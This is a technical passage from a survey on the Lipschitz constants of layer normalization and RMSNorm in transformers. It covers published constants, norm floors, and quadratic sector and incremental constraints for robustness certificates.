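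| Source | Norm | Published constant | Value for d = 4,096, ε or \|γ₂\| = 10⁻⁵ and gain 1 | Exact constant or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emadi | Euclidean | max\|γᵢ\|/√ε | 316 | 316 |
| Qi and colleagues | Euclidean | √d·max\|γᵢ\|/√ε | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Nagler | Euclidean | 4\|γ₁\|/\|γ₂\| | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | maximum | max\|γᵢ\|(d² − 2)/(d√ε) | 1.3 million | 4,000 to 4,400 |
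| Ye and colleagues | maximum | d·max\|γᵢ\|/√ε | 1.3 million | 4,000 to 4,400 |

The choice of norm also affects the bounds for the layers around the normalization. Kim and colleagues study a version of attention that compares tokens by distance. For a text of n tokens, their bound on its sensitivity grows no faster than log n in the maximum norm, but as √n·log n in the Euclidean norm. Emadi avoids the factor of √n by measuring each token's vector by its RMS and taking the largest value over the text. In this norm, averaging vectors with fixed attention weights never increases the size of a change, and layer normalization keeps its constant of max|γᵢ|/√ε. The resulting bound applies to the largest change in any one token, and converting it into a bound on the total change across all tokens can bring back a factor of √n.

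The constants in a product must all refer to compatible norms. Ye and colleagues multiply their maximum-norm constant for layer normalization by the largest singular values of the feed-forward matrices, which are Euclidean constants. This mismatch is harmless for the normalization layer because its Euclidean constant is smaller than the one they use. But using the Euclidean constant of 316 in a maximum-norm product would understate the layer's constant by a factor of more than 12 for vectors of 4,096 entries.

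### A factor of 316 at every normalization

The objection to accepting the worst case is that even the smallest correct constant is too large to be useful in a network of any depth. Emadi bounds a pre-norm transformer layer, with its attention and feed-forward sublayers, by

(1 + L_N·L_A)(1 + L_N·L_F),

where L_N, L_A and L_F are the constants of normalization, attention and the feed-forward sublayer. Suppose that L_A and L_F are both 1, which is generous. With L_N = 316, the bound for one layer is about 100,000.

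If one class score leads another by 10, and the difference between the scores changes no faster than the layer's output, the certified radius is 0.0001. With two layers it is about 10⁻⁹, less than a hundredth of the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit floating-point number, so the certificate rules out practically nothing. If both normalizations instead received vectors with RMS 1, L_N would be about 1 for small changes, and the same formula would give 4 per layer.

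The result also depends heavily on ε, which developers choose for numerical stability. With Keras' default of 10⁻³, the same calculation gives about 1,100 per layer. With DeepSeek V4's 10⁻⁶, it gives about a million, assuming ε is inside the root. Changing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ hardly changes the output for a vector with RMS 1, but it makes the one-layer bound about 900 times as large.

### When any finite bound is enough

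Defenders of the global constant can reply that many theorems only require it to be finite. A theorem that shows that a bound exists, or how an error shrinks as the data grow, can still hold when the constant is enormous.

Nagler's theorem is of this kind. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained once on simulated data sets. It then takes a new set of labeled examples as input and predicts the label of another case without further training. Nagler asks whether the prediction stabilizes as the number of examples, n, grows. For a one-layer network with bounded inputs and weights, he shows that replacing one example changes the output of attention by at most a constant divided by n. The rest of the network, including two normalization layers, multiplies this change by another constant, so with high probability the random variation in the prediction shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

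The constants in the proof are huge. Each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel) contributes 8e¹⁶, or about 71 million. Later steps multiply this by 32 and by the constants of the two normalization layers. The paper includes the ratio |γ₁|/|γ₂| only once, although two layers in a row should give its square. This error does not affect the theorem, since the square is also finite. Even if the ratio is 1, the total exceeds two billion, and the inequality restricts a probability only when n is above roughly 10¹⁸.

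Nagler also tested the predicted rate on TabPFN, a larger network of this type trained on data sets of up to about 1,000 examples. Across 500 simulated data sets, the variance fell in proportion to 1/n, which matches a typical deviation of 1/√n. So the theorem gives the right rate even at sample sizes where its numerical bound is useless.

A finite constant can also help compare designs. In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary attention with a sparse version in which each token attends only to the tokens that match it best. The sparse version often learned faster in their experiments. To explain this, they bound how quickly the training loss can change with the network's weights, because a smaller bound gives better guarantees for training and for performance on new data.

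Each of their transformer blocks contains two normalization layers, so the bound for a block includes the square of the normalization constant. They cite Kim and colleagues for that constant, but their own inequality uses Euclidean distance, so the right value to insert is 1/√ε. Its square is 1/ε, or 100,000 when ε = 10⁻⁵. The theorem then raises the block's bound to the power of the number of blocks. Normalization alone would contribute a factor of 10¹¹⁰ in the experiments that used 22 blocks.

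The same normalization constant enters the bounds for both kinds of attention, so the comparison does not depend on this number. The bounds differ in the spread of the matching scores, which is smaller when each token attends only to its best matches. Because a smaller upper bound does not prove that the loss itself changes more slowly, Ram and colleagues also estimated the models' Lipschitz constants and found improvements for the sparse version.

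Ye and colleagues rely on the constant even less. They modify attention to make image classifiers less overconfident, and they need normalization to have a finite constant so that the whole layer has one. Any positive ε makes normalization's constant finite, so 10⁻³⁰⁰ would work as well as 10⁻⁵. Their evidence for the modified network is its measured accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images.

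Emadi's bound falls between these uses and a numerical certificate. It does not depend explicitly on the length of the text, and one value covers every layer if the weights and normalization parameters stay within fixed limits. These properties hold whether L_N is 3 or 316. But L_N has to be small to certify a useful radius for a particular model. That requires knowing more about the vectors that reach the layer or changing the layer.

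## Second view: rely on a lower bound on the activation norm

The constant of 316 describes what happens at the origin. If every vector that reaches the layer has an RMS of at least r, the norm floor, then the two-point bound derived earlier gives

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖/√(r² + ε).

Any two vectors with RMS exactly r attain this bound, so no smaller constant works. With r = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the constant is 2 instead of 316. The choice of ε no longer matters much, since 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ also give 2.

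With this constant, Emadi's bound for one transformer layer falls from about 100,000 to 9, if the attention and feed-forward constants are both 1. The certified radius for a lead of 10 between two class scores then rises from 0.0001 to 1.1. The lower bound on the norm removes the large factor caused by activations near the origin, but the product of the layer bounds still grows exponentially with depth. For 24 such layers it is 9²⁴, or about 8 × 10²².

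One can assume a lower bound on the activation norm, measure it on sample inputs, prove it by following a set of inputs through the network, or enforce it through the network's design or a check at run time. The formula for the constant is the same in each case, but it holds for very different sets of inputs.

### The hole around the origin

The Jacobian alone is not enough to derive the constant. At any vector with RMS of at least r, the Jacobian stretches a small change by at most 1/√(r² + ε). A bound of this kind gave the global constant because the whole space is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. But the vectors with RMS of at least r fill all of space except a ball around the origin, and a line between two of them can cross that ball, where the bound need not hold.

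The shortcut can fail badly, even for d = 1. The map is then x/√(x² + ε), and its slope is at most 0.00008 wherever |x| is at least 0.5. But the output rises from almost −1 at x = −0.5 to almost 1 at x = 0.5, so the ratio of output change to input change for this pair is about 2, roughly 25,000 times the largest slope in the permitted set.

If the vectors have two or more entries, a path can go around the ball. Replacing the part of the line inside the ball with an arc on the ball's surface makes that part at most π/2 times as long. For r = 0.5, bounding the Jacobian along this path gives a constant of 3.14, which is valid but 57% too large. The two-point bound gives 2 without using a path.

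*ModHiFi* also avoids the difficulty by comparing the two vectors directly. *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) does not avoid it. Magarshak proposes a system that answers a new query from a stored computation if the query is close enough to an earlier one, as judged using Lipschitz constants. His lemma for layer normalization assumes that both inputs have variance of at least ε and gives a constant of γ/ε. In the proof, he bounds the Jacobian at single vectors and then draws a conclusion about pairs, without mentioning the hole.

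The conclusion happens to be true, because a variance of at least ε means a standard deviation of at least √ε. The two-point bound is then γ/√ε, which is smaller than γ/ε whenever ε is below 1. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 1, the two bounds are about 316 and 100,000. But a layer with ε inside the square root already has the Lipschitz constant γ/√ε for all inputs, so a lower bound of ε on the variance adds very little.

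### Floors that rest on an assumption

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, ask when adding a block to a trained network lowers its error on new data. Their networks normalize the sum z + h(z), where z is the running vector and h(z) is the new contribution. Part of Assumption 4 is that the length of this sum never falls below a positive number r_min, for any input, any layer and any weights the theory allows.

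This is a strong condition. It fails, for example, if any allowed weights give h(z) = −z at some input, even if training would never find those weights. The condition must hold for all allowed weights because the theorem bounds the gap between training error and true error for the whole class of networks at once.

Cheng and colleagues derive a constant of 2γ_max√N/r_min from the assumption, where N is the number of entries and γ_max is the largest gain in absolute value. Since r_min is a Euclidean length, the corresponding lower bound on the RMS is r_min/√N. The constant is twice the exact value for a layer without ε.

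They call the condition "an idealized non-degeneracy condition" and, in an appendix, remove the need for it by putting ε back into the layer. The constant then becomes 2γ_max/√ε, which is again twice the exact value because the proof, like Nagler's, adds two separate bounds.

They can accept this exchange because the product of the layers' constants enters their theorem only through a logarithm. For 48 layers with gains of 1 and residual branches with constant 1, replacing a floor of 0.5 with ε = 10⁻⁵ raises the logarithm of that product from about 99 to about 342. The theorem then requires about three and a half times as much data, if smaller terms are ignored. In a certificate, where the product enters directly, the same exchange would make the bound more than 10¹⁰⁵ times larger. So the appendix removes the need for a floor in their theory, but it does not help anyone who needs a certified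 radius.

### Floors measured on samples

*ModHiFi* studies how to remove parts of a trained model without access to its training data. Its main theorem bounds the resulting output error by the errors at the modified layer, assuming that activation norms stay above a positive lower bound "almost surely" (with probability 1). The paper acknowledges that such a bound is "technically not guaranteed" but supports the assumption with measurements on 100 samples from Alpaca, a data set of instructions and responses, in which the smallest norms stayed above zero.

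A sample of this size supports a much weaker claim. If the samples are independent, there is a 1 in 101 chance that the next text from the same source will have a smaller activation norm than any seen so far. We can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of texts from that source have a norm below the smallest one observed. The sample doesn't justify either estimate for texts from other sources.

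*ModHiFi* bounds an average error over ordinary data, but rare exceptions can still matter because the bound uses the square of the constant. Suppose that a floor of 0.5 holds for 999 texts in 1,000 and that the proof must use the worst-case constant for the remaining one. The average of the squared constants then rises from 4 to about 104, almost entirely because of that one text. The floor also has to hold in both networks being compared, the original and the one with parts removed.

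The units are also easy to confuse. *ModHiFi* states its lower bound r as a Euclidean length and rescales vectors to length 1, which gives a constant of 1/r. Ordinary RMSNorm rescales them to length √d. For a vector of 4,096 entries, a Euclidean lower bound of 0.5 is an RMS lower bound of only 0.0078, and the constant with ε = 10⁻⁵ is 119 instead of 2.

A proof can also depend on sampling less visibly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify which tokens an attention head attends to when the input changes slightly. For deeper layers, they approximate the network by its Jacobian at the original input. The error depends on how much the Jacobian can change within the surrounding set. They estimate the largest change from 30 sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2.

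A search for counterexamples across 450 combinations of input and perturbation size found none, which is evidence that the estimates are adequate for these models. Still, each estimate is the largest value among 30 points, so it may be lower than the true maximum if a small, steep region near the origin lies between them. Zhang and colleagues also give a proven closed-form bound that needs no sampling. On a four-layer test network, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of this bound, so using the bound instead would have made the error term at least 75 times larger.

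### Floors proved from the set of inputs

A certificate usually covers all inputs within some distance of one given input, the nominal point. Suppose the nominal point produces a vector with RMS 1 at the input to a normalization layer, and the preceding layers have a Lipschitz constant of 50 on this set of inputs, with all changes measured by their RMS.

A perturbation of size 0.01 can then move the vector by at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. By the triangle inequality, its RMS remains at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the layer's constant is 2. A perturbation of size 0.02 can move the vector by up to 1, which is just enough to reach the origin. The lower bound is then 0, and the constant returns to 316. The inputs in the set may all stay far from the origin, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

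Computing the floors in layer order avoids circularity, because each floor depends only on earlier layers. The order matters because each floor depends on the constant of the preceding layers, and those layers may include other normalization layers whose constants depend on floors of their own.

Suppose a network has three normalization layers, each preceded by a block with Lipschitz constant 5, and each layer's input has a nominal RMS of 1. If the network's input is perturbed by 0.01, the first layer's input can move by up to 0.05, so its RMS is at least 0.95 and the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.05. The second layer's input can move by up to 0.26, which lowers the RMS bound to 0.74 and raises the Lipschitz constant to 1.36. The bound on movement at the third layer is 1.79, which exceeds the nominal RMS, so there is no positive lower bound. Halving the perturbation restores a lower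 bound of 0.26 at the third layer.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) uses this order for networks without normalization. The method starts from a box of possible inputs and computes lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer. These limits determine how steep each activation function can be, and a semidefinite program uses the slope limits to compute a Lipschitz constant. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the local constant was 6.75 and the global one 14.38. Using the local constant instead of the global one raised the certified change per pixel from 0.028 to 0.059.

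The local constant depends on the radius of the set, and the radius that one can certify depends in turn on the constant. Hashemi and colleagues resolve this circularity by bisection. They try a radius, compute a constant valid for it, and adjust the radius. In a second application, the stability of a simple control system, the set of interest depends on a matrix the solver still has to find, so they compute the limits for a larger fixed set containing it. Either method would also work for norm floors.

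The range of a single neuron is an interval, so a bound on the slope over that interval also limits how much the output can change between any two points in it. The same argument fails for a set with a hole around the origin, because the line segment between two points may cross the hole, where the slope bound doesn't apply. A normalization layer therefore needs a bound that directly compares its outputs at any two points in the set.

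Lower limits on a norm are also harder to carry through a network than upper limits. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) first bounds the size of the activations everywhere, then uses these bounds to compute the Lipschitz constant. Upper limits are enough there because its transformer has no layer normalization. A lower limit may not carry over from one layer to the next, because a matrix can map a long vector to zero, and two long vectors can cancel when a residual block adds them. The worked example therefore starts from the norm at a nominal point and subtracts the largest possible movement.

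A verifier can instead pass lower and upper bounds for each entry from one operation to the next, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes. For layer normalization, the verifier would need a lower bound on the average of (xᵢ − μ)². *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) reports that the linear lower bound on each square is 0 when the range of xᵢ − μ includes 0.

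For example, suppose the nominal deviations from the mean are (1.667, −0.333, −0.333, −1), with standard deviation 1, and each can move by up to 0.4. The two middle ranges include 0, so they add nothing to the lower bound. The other two deviations have sizes of at least 1.267 and 0.6, so the best lower bound these ranges give on the standard deviation is √((1.267² + 0.6²)/4) = 0.70. If each deviation can move by up to 1.7, every range includes 0 and the lower bound is 0. Ranges tend to widen with depth, so this is a practical obstacle. The 2020 paper avoids it by removing the division by the standard deviation, which changes the model.

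### Comparing everything with one known input

The jump to 316 is less damaging if the certificate concerns a single input. A proof that no small change to a given text alters the model's answer only has to compare each altered text with the original, not the altered texts with each other. Running the model once on the original gives the RMS of every vector for that text.

The two-point bound divides by the average of the two vectors' divisors. If the original vector has RMS 1, the constant is therefore at most 1.99, the value found earlier for a comparison with the zero vector. The constants in the worked example are as follows.

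| Size of perturbation | Largest movement before the layer | Floor | Constant for any two inputs in the set | Constant for pairs that include the nominal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.019 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 1.90 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 316 | 1.99 |

A proof of this kind needs the nominal RMS to be reasonably large for every token at every normalization layer, and the person writing the certificate can look that value up. It does not need a lower bound for the altered inputs. The algebra in *ModHiFi* would not be enough here, because its intermediate step divides by the geometric mean of the two lengths, which goes to zero when either length does.

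A method still needs a lower bound on the activation norm over the whole set if it works with arbitrary pairs, as the semidefinite program of Hashemi and colleagues does, or if it has to bound the Jacobian throughout the set. A general guarantee about texts that nobody has yet run through the model also requires this lower bound.

For a large perturbation, the limited range of the output can give a tighter bound than any Lipschitz constant. Every output of φ has RMS below 1, so any two outputs differ by at most 2 in RMS. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this bound for single entries. After layer normalization, but before the gain and bias, the entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d, so each entry lies between −√(d − 1) and √(d − 1). For GPT-2, where d = 768, the limit is 27.7. This bound holds without a floor and at any depth. But it is the same for tiny and large perturbations,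 so it cannot show that a small change has a small effect.

### Which norm layer normalization needs

For layer normalization, the lower bound has to apply to the standard deviation rather than the activation norm, because the layer is steepest where all entries are equal, however large they are. Kim and colleagues treat equal entries as a trivial case with a Lipschitz constant of 0, which is correct only as long as the entries remain equal to each other when the input changes.

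Mixing up the two norms can make a certificate false. For example, a nominal vector with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 has an RMS of √10 ≈ 3.16. If the preceding layers can move it by 1, its RMS stays above 2.16, which would give a constant of 0.46. But the same movement can reduce the standard deviation to 0, where the constant is 316, nearly 700 times larger.

When the lower bound comes from a nominal point, the calculation in the worked example also holds for layer normalization if the nominal standard deviation replaces the nominal RMS. Centering never lengthens a vector, so a change with RMS 0.5 alters the standard deviation by at most 0.5.

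For layer normalization, the assumed lower bound must be on the norm of the centered vector. Cheng and colleagues assume a lower bound on the norm of z + h(z), which is enough for RMSNorm but not for layer normalization, although they intend their theory to cover both. Their appendix with ε avoids this problem by centering the vector first. *ModHiFi* assumes a lower bound for the centered vector in its result about the normalization layer, but its main theorem states the assumption for the activations themselves.

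### Floors that the system enforces

One can also build a floor into the layer. In a variant of their construction with one large constant, Ni and colleagues append k entries equal to 1 before RMSNorm, so the length of the extended vector can never fall below √k. For a vector t with N entries, the corresponding part of the output is

t · √((N + k)/(‖t‖² + k)).

The steepest slope is √((N + k)/k). For N = 4,096 entries, this is 64 when k = 1 and 1.41 when k = 4,096. As k grows, the output approaches t, so a high floor of this kind removes most of the normalization.

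Checking the bound at run time does not change the trained model. RMSNorm already computes s² for every vector, so comparing it with r² adds almost no computation, and layer normalization can do the same with σ². If any vector falls below the bound, the system can decline to answer or send the input to a person.

Any two inputs that pass the check at every layer satisfy the floor by construction, so the constant 1/√(r² + ε) applies to them even if an attacker wrote both. The two-point bound is essential here too, because inputs on a path between them might fail the check. The guarantee is only that no nearby input that passes the check can change the answer by more than the bound, so an attacker may still be able to trigger refusals.

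The check requires running the model, which Magarshak's system is meant to avoid. When the system answers a query from storage, that query never passes through the full network, so its activation variances are unknown. The earlier query did pass through, and a comparison with one known input needs only the earlier query's variances.

Sample measurements help in choosing the floor r. If r is the smallest value among 100 sample texts, the system will reject about one in 101 new texts from the same source. A lower r would mean fewer rejections but a larger constant.

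## Third view: give the solver sector and slope constraints

With a norm floor of 0.7, φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1.43. So does −φ, and a proof that uses only the constant has to cover both. This makes the bound looser than necessary in a residual network, where the layer's output is eventually added back to the vector it came from. A change in the output may add to the change already in that vector or cancel part of it, but the proof always has to assume that it adds.

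φ is better behaved than that. It multiplies every vector by a positive number, so it keeps the vector's direction. It also never reverses a change: if the input moves by Δx, the output moves by some Δφ with ⟨Δφ, Δx⟩ ≥ 0. Quadratic inequalities can express both properties, and a semidefinite program can combine them with the weights on either side of the layer. The trained model stays as it is.

### The sector constraint

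*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) uses several kinds of quadratic constraint for activation functions, including the sector constraint. A function of one variable lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines y = αx and y = βx.

The same idea works for φ. Suppose that the RMS of the input lies between r and R. Then φ(x) = kx, where k = 1/√(s² + ε) lies between

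α = 1/√(R² + ε) and β = 1/√(r² + ε).

For r = 0.7 and R = 1.4, these limits are 0.71 and 1.43. Now take any symmetric matrix Λ without negative eigenvalues. Writing φ for φ(x),

(φ − αx)ᵀΛ(βx − φ) = (k − α)(β − k)·xᵀΛx ≥ 0,

because none of the three factors is negative. Next take any skew-symmetric matrix S, which means that Sᵀ = −S. Then xᵀSx = 0 for every x, so

xᵀSφ = k·xᵀSx = 0.

Λ and S are multipliers that the solver chooses, like λ in the introductory example. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities*, a 2025 control-theory paper, states the sector condition with one fixed weight matrix in place of Λ. φ satisfies the condition for every Λ because it multiplies all the entries by the same number k. A function such as max(0, x) has a separate k for each entry, so in general the condition is guaranteed only for diagonal Λ.

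The output also satisfies ‖φ‖² ≤ d, which needs its own multiplier η ≥ 0. Twice the first inequality, twice the second and η times the third add up to one quadratic expression in x, φ and the constant 1, with this matrix:

| | x | φ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −2αβΛ | (α + β)Λ + S | 0 |
| φ | (α + β)Λ − S | −2Λ − ηI | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ηd |

The output bound excludes some outputs that the sector allows. The sector alone would let an input with RMS 1.4 produce an output with RMS 2, but the output of φ always has RMS below 1. A floor of 0.7 also keeps the output's RMS above 0.9999, which gives the solver another quadratic inequality to use. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) similarly states that, without ε, the output of the whole RMSNorm layer lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gain.

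Λ and S already cover every valid quadratic inequality in x and φ(x) that has no constant term. Substituting φ = kx into such an inequality gives xᵀP(k)x ≥ 0, where the entries of the matrix P(k) are quadratic in k. P(k) must have no negative eigenvalues for any k between α and β. By a standard theorem, P(k) is then a sum of squares plus (k − α)(β − k)Λ, where Λ is a fixed matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Any part of the original inequality that vanished in the substitution has the form of S.

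Even so, the sector constraint cannot provide a Lipschitz constant. Any conclusion from it must hold for every function in the sector, and *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) notes that this tends to make the results conservative. Here the sector includes functions that multiply one vector by 0.71 and vectors arbitrarily close to it by 1.43. These functions are discontinuous, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

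### The incremental constraint

To compare two inputs, the solver needs an inequality about Δx and Δφ. It comes from the fact that φ is the gradient of

g(x) = d√(s² + ε).

This follows directly from the derivative of the divisor found earlier. The matrix of second derivatives of g is therefore the Jacobian J. Its eigenvalues are all positive, so g is convex, and none of them exceeds 1/√ε. Fazlyab and colleagues recall a standard lemma about gradients of this kind, which in this case gives

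⟨Δφ, Δx⟩ ≥ √ε‖Δφ‖².

A norm floor improves the constraint, but the lemma no longer applies directly, because a line between two permitted inputs can cross the hole around the origin. The two-point identity behind the Dunkl–Williams inequality avoids the problem. Append √(dε) to both inputs, as before. The extra coordinate contributes nothing to the inner product, since it is the same in both, and dropping it from the outputs can only shorten their difference. The identity then gives

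⟨Δφ, Δx⟩ ≥ ½(√(sₓ² + ε) + √(s_y² + ε))·‖Δφ‖².

Write κ for √(r² + ε) if there is a floor r, and for √ε if there is none. In both cases

⟨Δφ, Δx⟩ ≥ κ‖Δφ‖².

Replacing κ with r gives a slightly weaker constraint that is also valid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the incremental constraint with κ implies that φ has Lipschitz constant 1/κ. The Lipschitz bound alone confines Δφ to a ball of radius ‖Δx‖/κ centered at zero, while the incremental constraint confines it to a ball of half that radius, with the segment from zero to Δx/κ as a diameter.

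The solver may multiply this inequality by any number λ ≥ 0, but it may not insert a general matrix Λ. To see why, let the input move from (1, 0) to (1, 1), with ε negligible. The output moves from (1.414, 0) to (1, 1). Its first entry falls by 0.414 although the first input entry has not changed, because the larger second input entry increases the divisor. A constraint on the first entry alone would require Δφ₁(Δx₁ − κΔφ₁) ≥ 0, but here the left side is −0.17κ.

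If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, the only valid multipliers are multiples of the identity matrix. Far from the origin, changes along x have almost no effect on φ. For a small change p + tx, where p is perpendicular to x, the output moves in the direction of p by nearly the same amount for every t. With Λ inserted, the constraint would require pᵀΛ(p + tx) to be essentially non-negative for both large positive and large negative t, which forces pᵀΛx = 0. A matrix that satisfies this for every perpendicular pair is a multiple of the identity. Skew-symmetric multipliers also fail, because Δφ and Δx are rarely parallel.

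The incremental constraint is also wider than the sector. For inputs with RMS between 0.7 and 1.4, the sector's lower limit is 0.71. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the incremental constraint's lower limit is about 0.000004, because φ removes nearly all of a change along x. Replacing this limit with zero barely loosens the constraint.

### The same property in associative memory

*Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the convex-gradient property for a different purpose. It builds a transformer-like block that works as an associative memory, a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy by repeatedly changing its state to lower an energy function. The proof that the energy never rises requires the Jacobian of layer normalization to have no negative eigenvalues. The paper establishes this by writing the layer, with ε and a single positive gain for all coordinates, as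 the gradient of a convex function. That function is g, apart from the gain, the centering and a term for the bias.

*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) presents the same formula as one case of a general recipe, in which every activation function is the gradient of a convex function. *Hierarchical Associative Memory, Parallelized MLP-Mixer, and Symmetry Breaking* (Karakida, Ota and Taki, 2024) leaves out ε and finds that the Jacobian maps the centered vector to zero. This is the zero eigenvalue along x derived earlier.

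The simplest explanation of why the layer never reverses a change uses a result from *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024). If we ignore ε, the gain and centering, φ(x) is the point in the ball of radius √d that has the largest inner product with x. Since φ(y) lies in the same ball, ⟨φ(x), x⟩ ≥ ⟨φ(y), x⟩, and likewise ⟨φ(y), y⟩ ≥ ⟨φ(x), y⟩. Adding these and rearranging gives ⟨φ(x) − φ(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0. Showing that the energy falls requires only this inequality. Proving a Lipschitz bound also requires the term κ‖Δφ‖², which comes from the limit on the slope.

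### A residual step with a minus sign

The map x − 0.1φ(x) shows how much the incremental constraint can gain. From the Lipschitz constant alone, a floor of 0.7 gives a bound of 1 + 0.1/0.7 = 1.14. Expanding the square and applying the constraint gives

‖Δx − 0.1Δφ‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 0.2⟨Δφ, Δx⟩ + 0.01‖Δφ‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − (0.2κ − 0.01)‖Δφ‖².

With κ = 0.7, the bracket is 0.13, so the right side is at most ‖Δx‖² and distances never grow. Over 48 such steps, the bound stays at 1, whereas 1.14⁴⁸ is more than 500.

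Without a floor, κ = 0.0032 for ε = 10⁻⁵, and the bracket is negative. If we then use ‖Δφ‖ ≤ 316‖Δx‖ for the remaining term, we get a bound of 30.6, hardly better than the 32.6 from the constant alone.

| Norm floor | Bound from the Lipschitz constant | Bound from the incremental constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| none | 32.6 | 30.6 |

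Close to the origin, the step multiplies every vector by about −30.6, so no valid proof could improve on the last value. A floor is therefore still needed with the constraint, but it can be much lower. Here a floor of 0.05 is enough, because the bracket is non-negative whenever κ is at least half the step size of 0.1.

The benefit also depends on the minus sign. For x + 0.1φ(x) with a floor of 0.7, both methods give 1.14, which is the true value because a change perpendicular to x grows by that factor. Training does not force a transformer's weights to oppose the residual stream, so the benefit in a real model depends on its weights.

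### Fixed points and pairs of inputs

Hashemi and colleagues formulate two problems, robustness and stability, with the same kind of inequality. The robustness problem compares any two inputs from a set. The stability problem concerns a system that feeds its output back as its next input, and compares each state with a fixed point, which is a state that the system maps to itself.

If the fixed point is the origin, the differences are x and φ(x), so the sector constraint applies with its full set of multipliers. For vectors with RMS between 0.7 and 1.4, it implies that subtracting 0.1φ(x) from x shortens every vector by at least 7%. But the distance between two vectors can stay the same. For example, two vectors that point in the same direction, with RMS 0.7 and 1.4, become vectors with RMS 0.6 and 1.3, which are just as far apart. A robustness proof that used the sector constraint for the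 difference between these vectors would be wrong, because it would imply that they had moved closer.

Stability about the origin is also the hardest case for φ. States that converge to the origin eventually fall below any positive lower bound on their size, so the upper limit of the sector has to be 1/√ε. In this example the origin is unstable, even though states farther out shrink.

If the fixed point x* is elsewhere, the proof needs the incremental constraint with one of the two inputs held at x*. In the form derived above, κ is at least the average of √(s*² + ε) and √ε, where s* is the RMS of x*. For s* = 1 this average is 0.502, whatever the other input is. The step x − 0.1φ(x) therefore never moves an input further from a known one with RMS 1, with no floor needed for the unknown input.

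The same idea gives certificates around a single text. Hashemi and colleagues define their local constraints for two input sets, which may differ, although their theorem for whole networks uses the same set for both. If one set contained only the nominal vector at each layer, every normalization constraint would use that vector's known RMS. The resulting bound would cover only comparisons with the nominal text.

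### Gain and centering in the neighboring matrices

The gain has to stay outside φ. If its entries differ, the Jacobian of γ ⊙ φ(x) is generally not symmetric, so the function is not a gradient. The change in output can also have a negative inner product with the change in input. For example, let γ = (3, 1), and let the input move from (3, 3) to (2, 1), so that Δx = (−1, −2). With ε negligible, φ moves from (1, 1) to (1.265, 0.632), and ⟨Δφ, Δx⟩ = 0.47. After the gain, the output change is (0.795, −0.368), and its inner product with Δx is −0.06. Hoover and colleagues avoid both problems by giving all coordinates the same gain.

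To certify an ordinary layer, we can move the gain γ into the matrix V that follows it, since V(γ ⊙ φ) = (V diag(γ))φ. This doesn't change the function the network computes, and the solver can then use the constraint that is valid for φ alone.

Unequal gains still affect the bound. Suppose that the combined matrix multiplies the first entry by −0.1 and the second by −0.2, and that the result is added to x. With a floor of 0.7, the Lipschitz constant alone gives a bound of 1.29, while the incremental constraint with λ = 0.304 gives 1.007. The second bound is tight because, for ε close to zero, a small step from a suitable vector at the floor attains it. Distances can therefore grow slightly, although each matrix entry on its own would shrink them.

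Centering should be done in the matrix before φ. Layer normalization returns a multiple of Cx, which usually points in a different direction from x, so the sector constraint with a general Λ and S holds only for Cx. If the preceding matrix is W, replacing it with CW gives φ the right input, and the floor then applies to the standard deviation, as required. The output of φ also has mean zero, so the following matrix can be changed from V diag(γ) to V diag(γ)C. This doesn't change the network, but it removes the effect of any nonzero mean in the output changes that the relaxed problem allows.

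### Constraints for other activation functions

LipSDP (2019) uses a semidefinite program to compute Lipschitz bounds for networks whose activation functions act on each entry separately and have slopes between 0 and 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to GroupSort, MaxMin and Householder activations, which act on groups of entries, as normalization does. GroupSort sorts each group in ascending order, and MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. The Householder activation reflects a group across a plane through the origin if the group lies on one side of the plane, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

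Their constraint for GroupSort uses the fact that sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, which gives one non-negative multiplier for each group. It also uses the fact that sorting preserves the sum of a group, which gives equalities whose multipliers can have either sign. The incremental constraint for φ has a similar structure, with the whole vector of a token as one group and a single multiplier. However, sorting can reverse a change, which φ never does. For example, moving from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) changes the input by (0.1, −0.1), but the sorted vector moves from (1, 2) to (0.9, 2.1), a change of (−0.1, 0.1).

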